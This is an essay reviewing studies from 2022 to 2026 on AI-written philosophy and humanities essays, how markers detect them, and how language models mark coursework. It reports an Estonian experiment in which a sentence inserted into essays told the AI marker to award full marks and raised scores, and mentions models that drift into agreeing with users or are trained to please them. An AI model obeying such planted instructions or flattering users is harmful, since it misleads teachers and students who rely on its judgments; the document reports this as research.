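*The Philosopher, the Bot, the Student, His Essay*, by the University of Maryland philosopher Allen Stairs (2023), describes a case from the first weeks of ChatGPT. In December 2022, Darren Hick, who teaches at Furman University, was grading a paper on David Hume and the paradox of horror, the puzzle of why people enjoy frightening stories. The paper was well written and stated the paradox correctly, but Hick thought the rest was "BS". He asked ChatGPT a similar question and got several short essays much like the student's. A detection program also classified the paper as AI-written, and the student confessed.

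Stairs connected Hick's word with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. When Stairs asked ChatGPT who Allen Stairs was, almost everything in the answer was wrong. It did well on other topics, giving a passable account of a point in quantum physics and a careful argument that Jane Austen probably doesn't mean race when she calls a character in *Mansfield Park* "black". Stairs attributed such successes partly to luck, because the program had absorbed enough good material to be right much of the time. He still thought it unwise to predict that such programs would never do better, since people manage to check facts by natural means.

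Hick's case shows that an expert could catch a ChatGPT essay, but teachers don't know about the ones they miss. *Hello GPT! Goodbye home examination?* (Farazouli, Cerratto-Pargman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with a blind trial in Sweden, in which 24 university teachers from four departments marked home exam answers by students and by ChatGPT. A summary of the same title on Stockholm University's website (2023) reports that 85.7 per cent of ChatGPT's philosophy answers passed, the highest rate of the four departments. The lowest was 37.5 per cent, in education.

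Six passes out of seven is 85.7 per cent, so the philosophers may have marked only a handful of AI answers. A pass is also well below an upper second. The trial is still useful because the philosophy markers, unlike Shapiro and Lele, did not know which answers were ChatGPT's. It supports Lele's view that ChatGPT could write a passable paper, but does not test Shapiro's A grade.

### Could the markers tell?

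The detection rates from these trials differ enormously, mostly because the markers were doing different jobs.

| Trial | What markers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Guessed the author after marking | Right about 30 of 40 AI essays and 24 of 28 student essays |
| Durham | Guessed the author after marking | Right 57 to 68 per cent of the time, depending on the marker |
| Stockholm | Marked blind, aware that ChatGPT might be involved | Suspected 14 to 23 per cent of ChatGPT's answers |
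| Reading | Marked as usual, unaware of the test | Flagged 4 of 63 AI scripts, and mentioned AI for 2 |

The Oxford markers were right about whether AI had written a text 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. AI writing may be easier to detect in Old English commentary, because a specialist can easily spot a false claim about a line of verse. The Durham essays were short and general, and markers there tended to suspect essays with dashes or numbered points.

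Even the Oxford rate would be of little use for catching cheats. If ten students in a class of 100 handed in AI essays, markers as good as Oxford's would suspect seven or eight of them and about 13 of the 90 honest students, so most of the accusations would be false.

Reading's markers had to decide whether to start a misconduct case, and presumably let many doubts pass. The 94 per cent miss rate is therefore better evidence of how well the exam system catches AI than of whether markers could tell AI scripts from students' scripts if asked. Scarfe and colleagues don't report how many real students the markers flagged, so it isn't clear that the four flagged AI scripts stood out.

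Training helped the Open University's markers find more AI answers at most levels, but it also led them to wrongly flag more students' work as AI-written. The signs they had learned to look for also appeared in students' answers, particularly those of weaker students. In *Do teachers spot AI?*, neither 89 novice nor 200 experienced schoolteachers could pick out ChatGPT's texts among students' essays, and both groups were too confident in their guesses.

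Farazouli and colleagues found that teachers at Stockholm marked differently from usual because they knew AI might be involved. The teachers were harder on the students' answers than on ChatGPT's, objected more to flaws of structure and style, and suspected several students of using a chatbot. This could also have affected the Oxford marks, since one marker there described a student's essay as the right information fed into a machine. The experiment itself didn't cause this problem at Reading.

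Newer models can pass as human in conversation with ordinary people, though conversation used to seem a more reliable test than an essay, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues assumed about their imitation of Dennett. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that participants who talked to a person and a suitably prompted model at the same time did no better than chance at telling which was which. The conversations were short and the participants weren't questioning the model about an essay, so a philosophy teacher with half an hour might still do better.

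### What the markers complained about

The models' best-known fault at the time was inventing references. Revell and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend criticism on monsters in Old English literature. It named relevant journals, an essay by J. R. R. Tolkien and Seamus Heaney's version of *Beowulf*. The remaining references were credited to the wrong people or made up, and all of them came with inaccurate summaries. Some markers at Reading became suspicious of answers because they cited work that didn't seem to exist.

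Invented references hardly affected the marks, because Bodnick's markers ignored citations and the Reading exams didn't require a list of references, where a false one is easiest to check. By June 2023 Stairs had noticed that ChatGPT gave true information about Hick once it could search the web. Search should make invented references rarer in the models of 2025 and 2026, but none of the earlier trials reports how often GPT-4's references were false, so there is no baseline for measuring the improvement.

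Markers also found the arguments generic. Bodnick's Spanish instructor gave a B partly because the essay had "no analysis", and the Stockholm teachers listed argument among ChatGPT's weaknesses. At Oxford, GPT-4 tended to describe a passage, while the best students explained how its sounds and words worked. Marks were higher than these comments suggest. One Oxford marker correctly identified the author of every essay and explained clearly what was wrong with GPT-4's, but still gave GPT-4's essays an average of 62, against 65 for the students'. In *AI, write an essay for me* (2023), teachers rated ChatGPT's argumentative essays above students'. Good structure and clean prose apparently compensated for much of the weakness in argument, and in 2026 researchers began to audit marking rubrics for this kind of problem.

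By 2025 philosophers were less reassured by the weak arguments. Jason Bridges, a colleague of the philosopher Brian Leiter, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 an essay task on the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In a Leiter Reports post titled *How much trouble are we in with the ChatGPT5?* (2025), Leiter answered, "A lot, it appears." The verdict rests on a single experiment, and the readers knew a machine had written the essay. Even so, it implies a large improvement on the C-level work that some philosophy teachers had reported on the same blog in 2023.

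The third complaint was that AI essays made little use of the texts. Unlike the students' commentaries, GPT-4's Oxford commentaries did not bring in critics or other poems. Some used the right technical term with the wrong evidence, and one praised the alliteration in a phrase from *Beowulf* that has none. Stockholm's teachers also found that ChatGPT's answers had too little to do with the course and its reading.

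Revell and colleagues suggested that teachers could exploit this weakness by requiring comparisons with other texts, but warned that it might not last. Bridges tested GPT-5 on a particular philosopher's work, Scanlon's, and the result didn't reassure Leiter. The Open University has also changed its advice. After its 2024 trial, the researchers recommended rewriting the questions that AI answered best. Its *Generative AI and Assessment toolkit v2* (2026) says that no assessment is "AI-proof" and tells staff to assume that students have powerful AI tools. It still recommends tasks that call for thinking AI "cannot easily" demonstrate, but this advice doesn't show how a 2026 model's essays would be marked against those of final-year students who have done the reading.

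## Newer models and the question of what marks measure, 2025 to 2026

The best-documented philosophy essay by a newer model is the one on Scanlon that Jason Bridges got from GPT-5 in September 2025. Leiter published the prompt and the essay on Leiter Reports, so anyone can compare the result with what philosophy teachers ask for.

### An A for an essay on Scanlon

In Scanlon's theory, contractualism, an act is wrong roughly if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Bridges asked for 1,000 words arguing that the theory is meant to recognise the claims other people make on us, but "fails to take full account" of how our moral reasons come from people we encounter as particular human beings. He supplied no readings or marking criteria.

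GPT-5's main objection is that Scanlon's test makes the other person generic, because asking whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle leaves out the faces and histories of the people in front of us. GPT-5 then writes a reply on Scanlon's behalf, that we can reject a principle permitting indifference to a friend's suffering because friendship itself gives us reasons. Its response is that this reply counts friendship only as a type of reason anyone might have, and leaves out the particular friend. GPT-3's short remarks in Dennett's style had lacked this kind of exchange between objection and reply.

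A strict marker could still find a good deal wrong. Two of the four numbered sections contain the same exchange about friendship, once with a suffering friend and once with a betrayed one. GPT-5 also has Scanlon reply that his theory doesn't set out to explain moral motivation, but motivation is a central topic of his book *What We Owe to Each Other*, where he argues that we have reason to want to live with others on terms they could not reasonably reject. This is the kind of misreading that Pryor warns students about. The essay also omits an obvious defence of Scanlon, that a principle can explain why betraying friends is wrong while my reason for being loyal is still my friend.

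Bridges gave his own verdict three days later, in Leiter Reports' *More on LLMs from Jason Bridges* (2025). He listed the thoughts that would soon tempt even an ideal student, the first being that a language model can produce "an A range paper with no effort on my part", and added that he had verified this with GPT-5. He was presumably referring to the Scanlon essay, but he doesn't say so, or say how many essays he tried.

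The grade is believable despite the faults, since good students make similar mistakes. It puts the essay among good students' work, but As are now so common at universities like Harvard that it doesn't necessarily put the essay above most students' work. Bridges also made one of the hardest decisions himself by giving GPT-5 the thesis in the prompt. A student writing on Scanlon normally has to work out which of many possible complaints is worth pressing.

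Most of the philosophers who replied to Leiter took the essay's quality for granted and discussed how to stop students from handing in such work. One used to set very recent articles that the models didn't know, but stopped because students can now upload the articles. Bridges moved his course on the philosophy of AI to handwritten exams in class. Leiter replaced the take-home exams he had set for decades with a four-hour exam in class. These changes are better evidence of what they believed than Leiter's phrase "alarmingly competent", because people don't usually make such changes because of a program that writes C papers.

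Most of the critics had smaller complaints. One wanted an example to illustrate Scanlon's view, and another counted 1,303 words where Bridges had asked for 1,000. A political scientist raised a more serious problem, that models still gave wrong or invented page references. The Scanlon essay has no such errors because it gives no page references, even for a phrase it puts in quotation marks. These criticisms are much milder than one from December 2024, when a business ethics teacher wrote on Leiter Reports that models couldn't competently explain how Milton Friedman's shareholder theory differs from R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder theory.

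### What 2026 models have written

No published trial appears to have had philosophers blind-mark student-style essays by a 2026 model, with or without real students' essays for comparison. The same seems true of the other humanities. The *AI Philosophy Competition* is a different kind of test, because people may have helped guide the essays its philosopher judges read.

The closest example is a history paper from the summer of 2026, which the historian Mark Humphries describes in Generative History's *No more muddling through*. He told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to complete an old assignment from a class on the First World War. He also gave it six books he had written or edited and several of his articles. The model asked what level he wanted, chose shell shock in the Canadian Expeditionary Force as its topic, took notes on his books, searched the web for open-access sources, and wrote a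 paper of 12 to 15 pages with a bibliography.

Humphries checked the long quotations against the originals, along with a sample of the page numbers, and found no errors. He writes that a year earlier the best models couldn't cite page numbers even when he gave them the documents. His check is fairly convincing because he knew some of the sources as well as anyone could. It suggests that looking for invented references is becoming a poor way to catch AI papers.

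His grade is harder to interpret. He calls the writing "not very good nor engaging" and the findings "pretty boilerplate", and in the same sentence gives the paper an A to A+. He knew that a machine had written it, and he marked only this one. But if he would give a student the same grade for it, then a student can get an A+ in that course by meeting the requirements accurately, without having anything interesting to say.

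University of Copenhagen's *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which sixteen American law professors wrote 40 questions for contracts courses, then rated answers by AI and by other professors without knowing which were which. They rated the AI's answers higher. Questions about contracts, like philosophy questions, often require weighing considerations that point in different directions, and professors are a tougher comparison than students. But these were short answers for tutoring, which don't require choosing a thesis and defending it for several pages.

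### Where the points came from in Korea

Humphries's A+ raises the question of what earns a high mark. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined this by breaking a total score into its parts. They went back to a study in which three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature had scored 30 argumentative essays out of 100. Pupils had written six of the essays, two each at elementary, middle and high school level. GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all older than GPT-5, had written the other 24, with instructions to write at the same levels.

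The three readers first guessed whether a pupil or a machine had written each essay in a separate set. After the researchers told them the answers, the readers discussed the typical features of each kind and helped write a rubric with 16 criteria. They then scored the 30 new essays without labels, but noted whether they thought a pupil or a machine had written each one. The rubric therefore partly reflects differences the readers had already noticed, and their suspicions about authorship could have affected any of the scores.

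The models averaged 71.79 and the pupils 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points. It breaks down as follows:

| Criterion | Models' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other orthographic norms | 4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 3.47 |
| Complete paragraphs | 2.47 |
| Sentence construction | 2.15 |
| Sufficient evidence | 2.06 |
| Seven other criteria on which the models led | 8.53 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |
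| Creative expression | −0.75 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creative content | −3.06 |

Orthography and register account for 8.19 points, or 45 per cent of the gap. The readers gave the models full marks for orthography in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. Few of these points would be available in a philosophy course, where nearly every student can spell and write in an academic tone, and markers don't normally give points for either.

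Without the two criteria for form, the models would still be about ten points ahead, and they averaged 26 out of 40 for content against the pupils' 20. Much of this lead probably comes from comparing the models with young children. The pupils' average rose by 21.5 points from elementary to high school, and the gap shrank from 24.75 points to 8.63. High-school pupils are the closest of the three groups to university students, but they wrote only two of the essays.

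The pupils had the highest average for creative content and tied with Qwen2 for creative expression. This is weak evidence that people still write more original essays, because the readers disagreed most about creativity and natural phrasing. The reliability of their averaged scores, where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for the total but only 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. They may also have found an essay less creative because they suspected that a machine had written it.

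Both groups scored low on creativity, with the pupils averaging 5.8 points out of 20 and the models 2.0. Creativity would have had to count almost six times as much for the pupils to match the models overall, so small changes in the weights wouldn't have removed the models' lead.

### Full marks in Estonia

Pupils in Estonia write a 400-word essay as part of their final school exam. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether language models could help to mark these essays. As a side experiment, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, write 20 essays about freedom of speech. Nineteen got the maximum of 27 points, and the other got 26 because of spelling errors. Human markers had given an average of 13.95 to 764 pupils who sat a trial version of the exam.

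These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4.1 also marked the 20 essays. When it marked the pupils' essays with the same instructions, it gave them an average of 18.2, over four points more than the human markers did. The gap is therefore a little under nine points when GPT-4.1 marks both sets, rather than thirteen. No human marked the 20 essays, and a human might have taken off points that GPT-4.1 didn't. A model may also favour prose like its own.

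GPT-4.1 had other advantages. Karjus and colleagues turned the marking rubric into writing advice and put it in the prompt with two source texts. Pupils can read the same criteria before the exam, but they write under time pressure. Some pupils in the trial also made little effort, and a few wrote only a title or a handful of words.

The rubric has nine criteria worth three points each. Five cover vocabulary, syntax, spelling, punctuation and formatting, so GPT-4.1 could get 15 of the 27 points for correct and suitable language. The other four cover the title and introduction, the use of sources, the argument and the conclusion. Full marks on all nine show that GPT-4.1 found nothing to take points off for, but they can't show how good the argument was, because an adequate argument and a brilliant one might both get three points.

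Another of the experiments shows that something other than quality could easily affect GPT-4.1's marks. Karjus and colleagues took 100 essays by younger pupils and added a sentence to each one that told the marker to give the maximum score. The essays gained 6.4 points on average, and one gained 16.

### Can a machine's mark stand in for a lecturer's?

Models could mark thousands of AI philosophy essays cheaply, if their marks were close enough to a lecturer's. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, checked how close the marks were, using much newer models than GPT-4.1. In March 2026 they had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 real psychology assignments that lecturers at three British universities had already marked. The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments, chose the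 best version for each model, and tested it on the remaining 608.

The models agreed with the lecturers about the degree class 55 to 62 per cent of the time at Cambridge, 48 to 57 per cent at Nottingham, and only 34 to 37 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. They were fairly accurate on middling work and far off at both ends of the scale:

| Lecturer's mark | Average error of the machine marks |
|---|---|
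| Below 50 | 11.6 too high |
| 50–59 | 2.9 too high |
| 60–64 | 1.7 too low |
| 65–69 | 3.9 too low |
| 70 or more | 11.9 too low |

Some of this pattern would appear with a human second marker too. A lecturer's mark is partly luck, so the essays with the highest marks include some lucky ones, which a second marker will tend to mark lower. Corsi and colleagues cite older studies in which the correlation between two psychology markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If the correlation were 0.6 and both markers spread their marks equally widely, essays that one marker put ten points apart would be six points apart on average for the other. For the models, the average gap was only 2.5 to 3 points, so they do compress marks towards the middle.

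The selected prompts included how often each grade occurred, so the models could have given every assignment the average mark without reading it. If the marks roughly follow a bell curve, this would have missed the lecturer's mark by an average of about 8.9 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.6 at Nottingham. The models' average errors there were 8.3 to 8.6 and 5.1 to 5.9 points, respectively. Reading the assignments clearly helped only at Cambridge, where the models' average errors were 5.0 to 6.3 points, compared with about 7.2 for giving every assignment the average mark.

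Using several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of the assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Neither telling them not to bunch their marks in the middle nor giving them the full rubric improved any of them, and the rubric made Gemini less accurate.

Other studies have found similar problems. William Kay and colleagues had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 bioscience essays, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans*. ChatGPT gave weak essays higher marks than human markers had and strong essays lower marks, with a difference of 40 marks out of 100 in one case. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier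 Italian study, tested five older models on 67 psychology essays. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 gave almost every essay close to the maximum of 30, and none of the five models agreed significantly with the human markers.

GPT-4.1 gave Estonian pupils marks that were too high, while GPT-5.4 gave British students marks that were on average two to three points too low. To correct a model's mark for an AI philosophy essay, researchers would therefore first have to compare that model's marks with philosophers' marks for similar essays. The British results suggest that an AI essay worth a first might get a mark in the low 60s, and the Estonian results suggest that a mediocre essay might get full marks.

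Machine marking seems to have gone better in law, where models can match professors, according to Leiter Reports' *AI grades law school exams about as well as human law professors* (2025). Law exams, like Caplan's midterm, often award points for particular items, which a model can check for more easily than it can judge a whole argument.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) finds that newer models are also typically better at judging philosophical arguments than older ones from the same company. In a fairly typical failure, the model reached a wrong conclusion after hardly any thinking. Giving it worked examples that encourage longer reasoning prevents some of these failures. According to the same paper, a more capable model can be a worse judge if its developer has trained it harder to please people, which would be a serious fault in a marker.

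Human marks are not a very reliable standard either. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) uses what appear to be the Durham physics essays, and reports that the five markers did not agree on which essays were better. Pryor's confidence that markers will agree therefore looks misplaced, at least for essays this short. The disagreement also makes a single reader's grade, such as Bridges's or Humphries's, less informative than it sounds.

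### Do marks reward form?

In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, Sarfraz Manzoor describes an experiment with his writing class at University College London in 2026. He gave the students one of his newspaper columns and an imitation by ChatGPT, printed in the same format, and asked what they thought. Most preferred ChatGPT's and called it better argued and more clearly structured. Many of them were from abroad and had missed the British references in his column. He also learned that they had been taught to value clear signposting and smooth transitions, and that those who subscribed to newspapers were the least impressed by ChatGPT.

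A reader commenting below Leiter Reports' *AI will destroy universities* (2026) made a broader version of this complaint. The reader argued that large classes and rubric-driven grading had long ago turned essays into standard products judged by coarse criteria, so AI has exposed a system that was already weak. Someone replied that an AI had very obviously written the comment. The commenter answered that people should engage with the argument and not the style, and the two sides continued to disagree about whether it matters who wrote an essay.

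Karjus and colleagues conclude only that the Estonian scores show how far current rubrics describe features of a text that a model can reliably produce on demand. This seems right for their exam, where the prompt listed the features. It does not hold for all marking, because lecturers' marks in the British study had little to do with the surface of the writing.

Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. Together with the university, these features explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the models' combined marks but only 11.1 per cent in the lecturers'. Averaging several models exaggerates the difference by removing some random error, but the figure for each model alone was still at least 32 per cent. More complex sentences went with higher marks from the models but made no detectable difference to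 the lecturers' marks. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes the models as rewarding "style over substance". The variation in the lecturers' marks must have come mostly from things these features missed, such as whether the psychology was right, and from a fair amount of chance.

Some readers seem to mark AI prose down. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers personal essays, which readers use to learn about a particular applicant. In one part of the study, five readers rated up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written, for quality and for how likely they were to be AI-written. Most of the readers could tell the two kinds apart, though imperfectly, so some of the penalty may come from suspicion rather than from the writing.

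The Korean and Estonian scores therefore provide little evidence of how well models write philosophy. They show that models write correctly and in the expected form, which earns them many points over children or teenagers when the rubric counts errors. University philosophy students mostly have those skills already. The Oxford and Reading trials are more relevant even though they used GPT-4, because university markers graded its work and students' work by the same standards.

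Form can still affect marks near the top. Lancaster doesn't require originality for a first, so a model that writes very clearly and gets the philosophy right could earn one there with familiar ideas. The Scanlon essay is well structured but gets part of the philosophy wrong. A marker who had not read Scanlon recently might easily miss the error, especially because the essay sounds confident. Paul Sagar, the political theorist whose article prompted the discussion on Leiter Reports, says that a tone of authority that takes people years to acquire gives away AI work in his field. In a professional's essay, the same tone would usually be a sign of knowledge.

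### What a grade says about the student

Even if a model's essay deserves its A, the grade is no longer evidence of what the student can do. The philosopher Kate Manne tells her students that an argumentative essay doesn't matter at all for its own sake, and that she can't help them grow as thinkers and writers if they use AI. A philosopher replying to Sagar worried, like Shapiro's critic, about false testimony, and could no longer be confident that students had done the work their grades certified.

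There is some evidence that grades have become less informative. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied how grades changed in courses whose tasks AI can do. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* reports that grades rose where students did writing or coding at home, but not to the same extent in exams taken in person. If students had become better writers and programmers, their exam results should have improved too. The pattern suggests that AI did part of the work and that teachers gave it good marks, mostly without knowing.

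This is indirect evidence about the quality of AI essays, but it has an advantage over Bridges's test because the teachers were marking normally. However, it doesn't separate philosophy from other subjects and can't show how much of each paper a student wrote.

One philosophy teacher, in Globe Opinion's *AI was ruining my college philosophy*, responded by having a class write a single essay together and grading the students on their individual contributions, which they had to explain and defend to each other. Others, like Bridges and Leiter, have gone back to exams. One of Bridges's readers, like Shapiro earlier, thought exams a poor substitute because they mostly test memory and quick drafting and leave no time for a considered response. Exams make it much more likely that students did the work themselves, but the work is easier than the essay it replaces.

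## From student essays to professional philosophy, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Jason Bridges thought GPT-5 could earn an A for a student essay. Such an essay doesn't have to tell specialists anything new, but a journal article has to convince referees who know the literature that it adds something. During 2026 philosophers began to hold AI-written work to this higher standard, partly because they were already seeing so much of it.

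Strohmaier (2026), who works on both philosophy and AI at Cambridge, says in *AI for Philosophy* that journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality. He still expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, which would make the subject depend more on money for computing. The philosopher Seth Lazar says that today's systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper", meaning produce one in a single attempt. Justin Weinberg, who edits Daily Nous, quotes him in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026). It takes an expert to tell whether a plausible paper is also good, and in the autumn of 2026 a competition recruited a panel of experts to try to judge this.

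### The first AI Philosophy Competition

Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley organised the competition, with funding from the research organisation Forethought. According to Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, the competition is meant to gauge what AI can do in philosophy "in a way transparent to the philosophical community".

Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, but people could guide it. Entrants also had to explain in a methodology report how they produced each essay. The judges include at least twelve philosophers, among them David Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, and Hilary Greaves, who works on ethics and decision theory. The prizes total $11,000, with $6,000 for the three best essays and $5,000 for creative methods.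 The organisers will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

The methodology reports should show how much a person contributed, which many of the student trials did not. An entrant who supplied a thesis and corrected four drafts has demonstrated something different from one who typed a one-sentence prompt. The reports will be most useful if they also include the number of essays the entrant threw away.

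Autonomous AI agents may also enter, but each needs a "human custodian", who gives a real name and email address and can handle the submission without counting as its author. Weinberg received an email about this rule from an agent calling itself Clips, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to the email, it had written an essay of about 2,300 words in a single session, with no premises from a person, but couldn't find a custodian. Weinberg wondered whether the email was a prank. If the account is true, the rule was keeping out the sort of entry that would show what a model does without help.

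The panel is well qualified to say whether the best essays are good philosophy, but it can't say how they compare with what people write, because the competition has no human entries. A judge who thinks the winner is as good as a typical journal article will be comparing it with articles from memory. The judges also know that AI wrote most of what they are reading, and suspicion of AI may have changed some marks in the student trials. The organisers could have dealt with both problems by mixing in some unlabelled papers by graduate students, though this would have given the judges more to read. The winner will also be the best of many entries, so it will be better evidence of what a keen user can get from AI than of what a typical AI essay is like.

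Judges' standards may shift as well. Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions and were interviewed about AI. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have learned to see what the answers lacked, or they may have raised their standards because AI had met them. The second explanation would be easier to rule out if judges wrote down, before reading any essays, what a good one has to do.

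### A prize that hides the AI

The Marc Sanders Foundation, which awards several philosophy prizes, has come closer to comparing AI work with human work. In December 2026 it announced a "pilot, one-time" prize for essays in the philosophy of mind that may use AI, alongside its usual prize, which doesn't allow AI assistance. *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027* (Weinberg 2026) gives the rules. The two contests have the same administrator, David Sosa of the University of Texas at Austin, and the same deadline, the end of February 2027. Each pays $20,000, up from the usual $5,000, and *Analytic Philosophy* will publish both winners.

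Entrants for the new prize must remove anything that identifies them, as is normal for anonymous submission, and anything that reveals whether they used a language model, or which one. AI is optional, so a judge can't assume that a given paper had help. Entrants are trusted to disclose their use of AI in full, including their prompts. They presumably send this separately, since it can't appear in the essay.

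The foundation defines assistance broadly. A paper counts as AI-assisted if a model contributed to any argument, distinction, objection or piece of evidence, or did a significant share of the writing. Fixing typos, grammar and citation formatting doesn't count. Authors decide for themselves whether their papers count as AI-assisted.

Weinberg thinks one aim is to compare philosophers who work with AI and philosophers who work without it. They would be professionals or near-professionals, since the traditional prize is for graduate students and scholars within 15 years of their doctorate, according to the Marc Sanders Foundation's *Philosophy of Mind*. But readers of the two winning papers will know which contest each came from, and one winner from each is very little evidence. Comparing papers within the new contest would be fairer, because its judges don't know who used AI. That requires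 enough people to enter papers written without AI, and they have little reason to, since they could compete for the same money in the traditional contest, where nobody is supposed to use it.

The traditional contest also relies on its entrants not to use AI. If some secretly do, the two groups will look more alike than they should. The same may have happened at Reading, when GPT-4's exam scripts were compared with those of real students. Neither contest tests AI working alone.

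### How much AI text the journals already contain

Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance (*How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?*, Daily Nous, 2026).

Noichl ran 11,957 published papers through MELD, an open-source program for detecting AI text. MELD is a language model with further training on texts known to come from people or from AI. It compares each token of a paper with stored examples of both kinds and computes a score. Noichl set the score above which a paper counts as AI-assisted so that MELD would wrongly flag 1 per cent of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT. In its developers' own test, MELD caught 99.7 per cent of the AI texts at the same false-positive rate.

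False positives make little difference to a figure of 12 per cent. If MELD flagged 120 papers in every 1,000 and worked as well as in its developers' test, about 111 of them would have had AI help and nine would be false alarms. Missed papers could matter more. Noichl suspects that MELD is weaker on text from the newest models, and if it caught only half of the AI-assisted papers, the true share would be about 22 per cent. However, the false-positive rate may have risen since 2022 if people who read a lot of AI prose have begun to write like it.

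Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) advises referees against using detectors, partly because their accuracy seems questionable. Noichl thinks the best ones have become fairly reliable over the past year. These positions are compatible, because nine false alarms in 120 hardly affect an estimate for the whole field, but a referee who accused all 120 authors would be wrong about nine of them.

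Noichl was looking for any text that a model had written or revised, including a philosopher's own paper that a model had translated or polished, so the 12 per cent isn't a count of papers that AI wrote. The estimate also misses help that leaves no trace in the prose. If an author took the central objection from a chatbot but wrote it up without one, the paper would count as AI-assisted under the Sanders rules, but MELD would probably miss it.

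An article by Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, comes much closer to being written by AI. According to a Daily Nous introduction reposted on bubbles.town, Goldstein supplied the thesis, focused the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, and Anthropic's Claude did the rest. He compares his part to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a PhD student. He is the only listed author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments. Linacre (2026) reports in *Philosophically speaking* that the journal knew this when it published the article in August 2026, and that its editor hoped to start a discussion of questions such as how prominently authors should disclose AI use.

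The article shows that a model's prose can appear in a leading journal when an expert chooses the idea and checks the work. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could have found a thesis worth defending. The journal also wanted to provoke a debate, so its decision to publish isn't clear evidence of the article's quality. In an earlier essay, *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl doubted that systems like the best ones then available could produce interesting philosophy on their own, but thought they were already useful for organising the literature. Published papers with some AI assistance are consistent with that view.

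### Can models do philosophy when nobody can check the answer?

A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which a new model solved many open problems in mathematics. Philosophy has no comparable way to check arguments, so if a model argues that free will is compatible with determinism, no program can confirm that it is right.

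Some of the checking can be automated. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros have built a prototype, Pensatura, which records arguments, their premises and the objections to them, and uses Lean to check the arguments it has formalized. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) hopes it will provide "philosophy on demand" for people with decisions to make. But Lean can only establish that a conclusion follows from its premises, and philosophers mostly argue about the premises. Lean would accept "all promises are binding; this is a promise; so this is binding" without any evidence that all promises are binding.

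In *Ravens and robots*, the economist John Quiggin (John Q, 2026) describes running into the problem while using OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, for a paper on Carl Hempel's paradox of confirmation. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "every non-black thing is not a raven", so a white shoe, which fits the second claim, should also support the first. Quiggin objected that in a world with one raven and one shoe whose colours are independent, seeing that the shoe is white gives no information about the raven's colour.

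According to Deep Research, the statistician I. J. Good had made a more complicated version of this argument in the 1960s without settling the dispute. Its replies defended the majority view vigorously, which led Quiggin to refine his position, but they eventually agreed with him, as he says language models usually do. In mathematics he could have checked whether there was a good reason for the change, but here he couldn't tell whether it came from the strength of his argument or only from his persistence.

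The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post published by Forethought, which is also paying for the competition. The blogger rates current models above most undergraduates and below PhD students, and gives about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, but sets no date for this.

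The main argument is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with every sign of age. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, and the ability to do philosophy came as a by-product of general intelligence. If that ability could arise by accident, developers who aim for it should be able to do better. The obvious objection is that we know moral truths only because they depend on our own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog answers that this can't explain knowledge of whether God exists, and that AI could study our attitudes anyway.

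The argument works best for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. But the blogger also claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle that philosophers still disagree about. If intelligent people have argued for decades without agreeing, intelligence may not be enough to settle such questions, and they are the ones we would most want help with.

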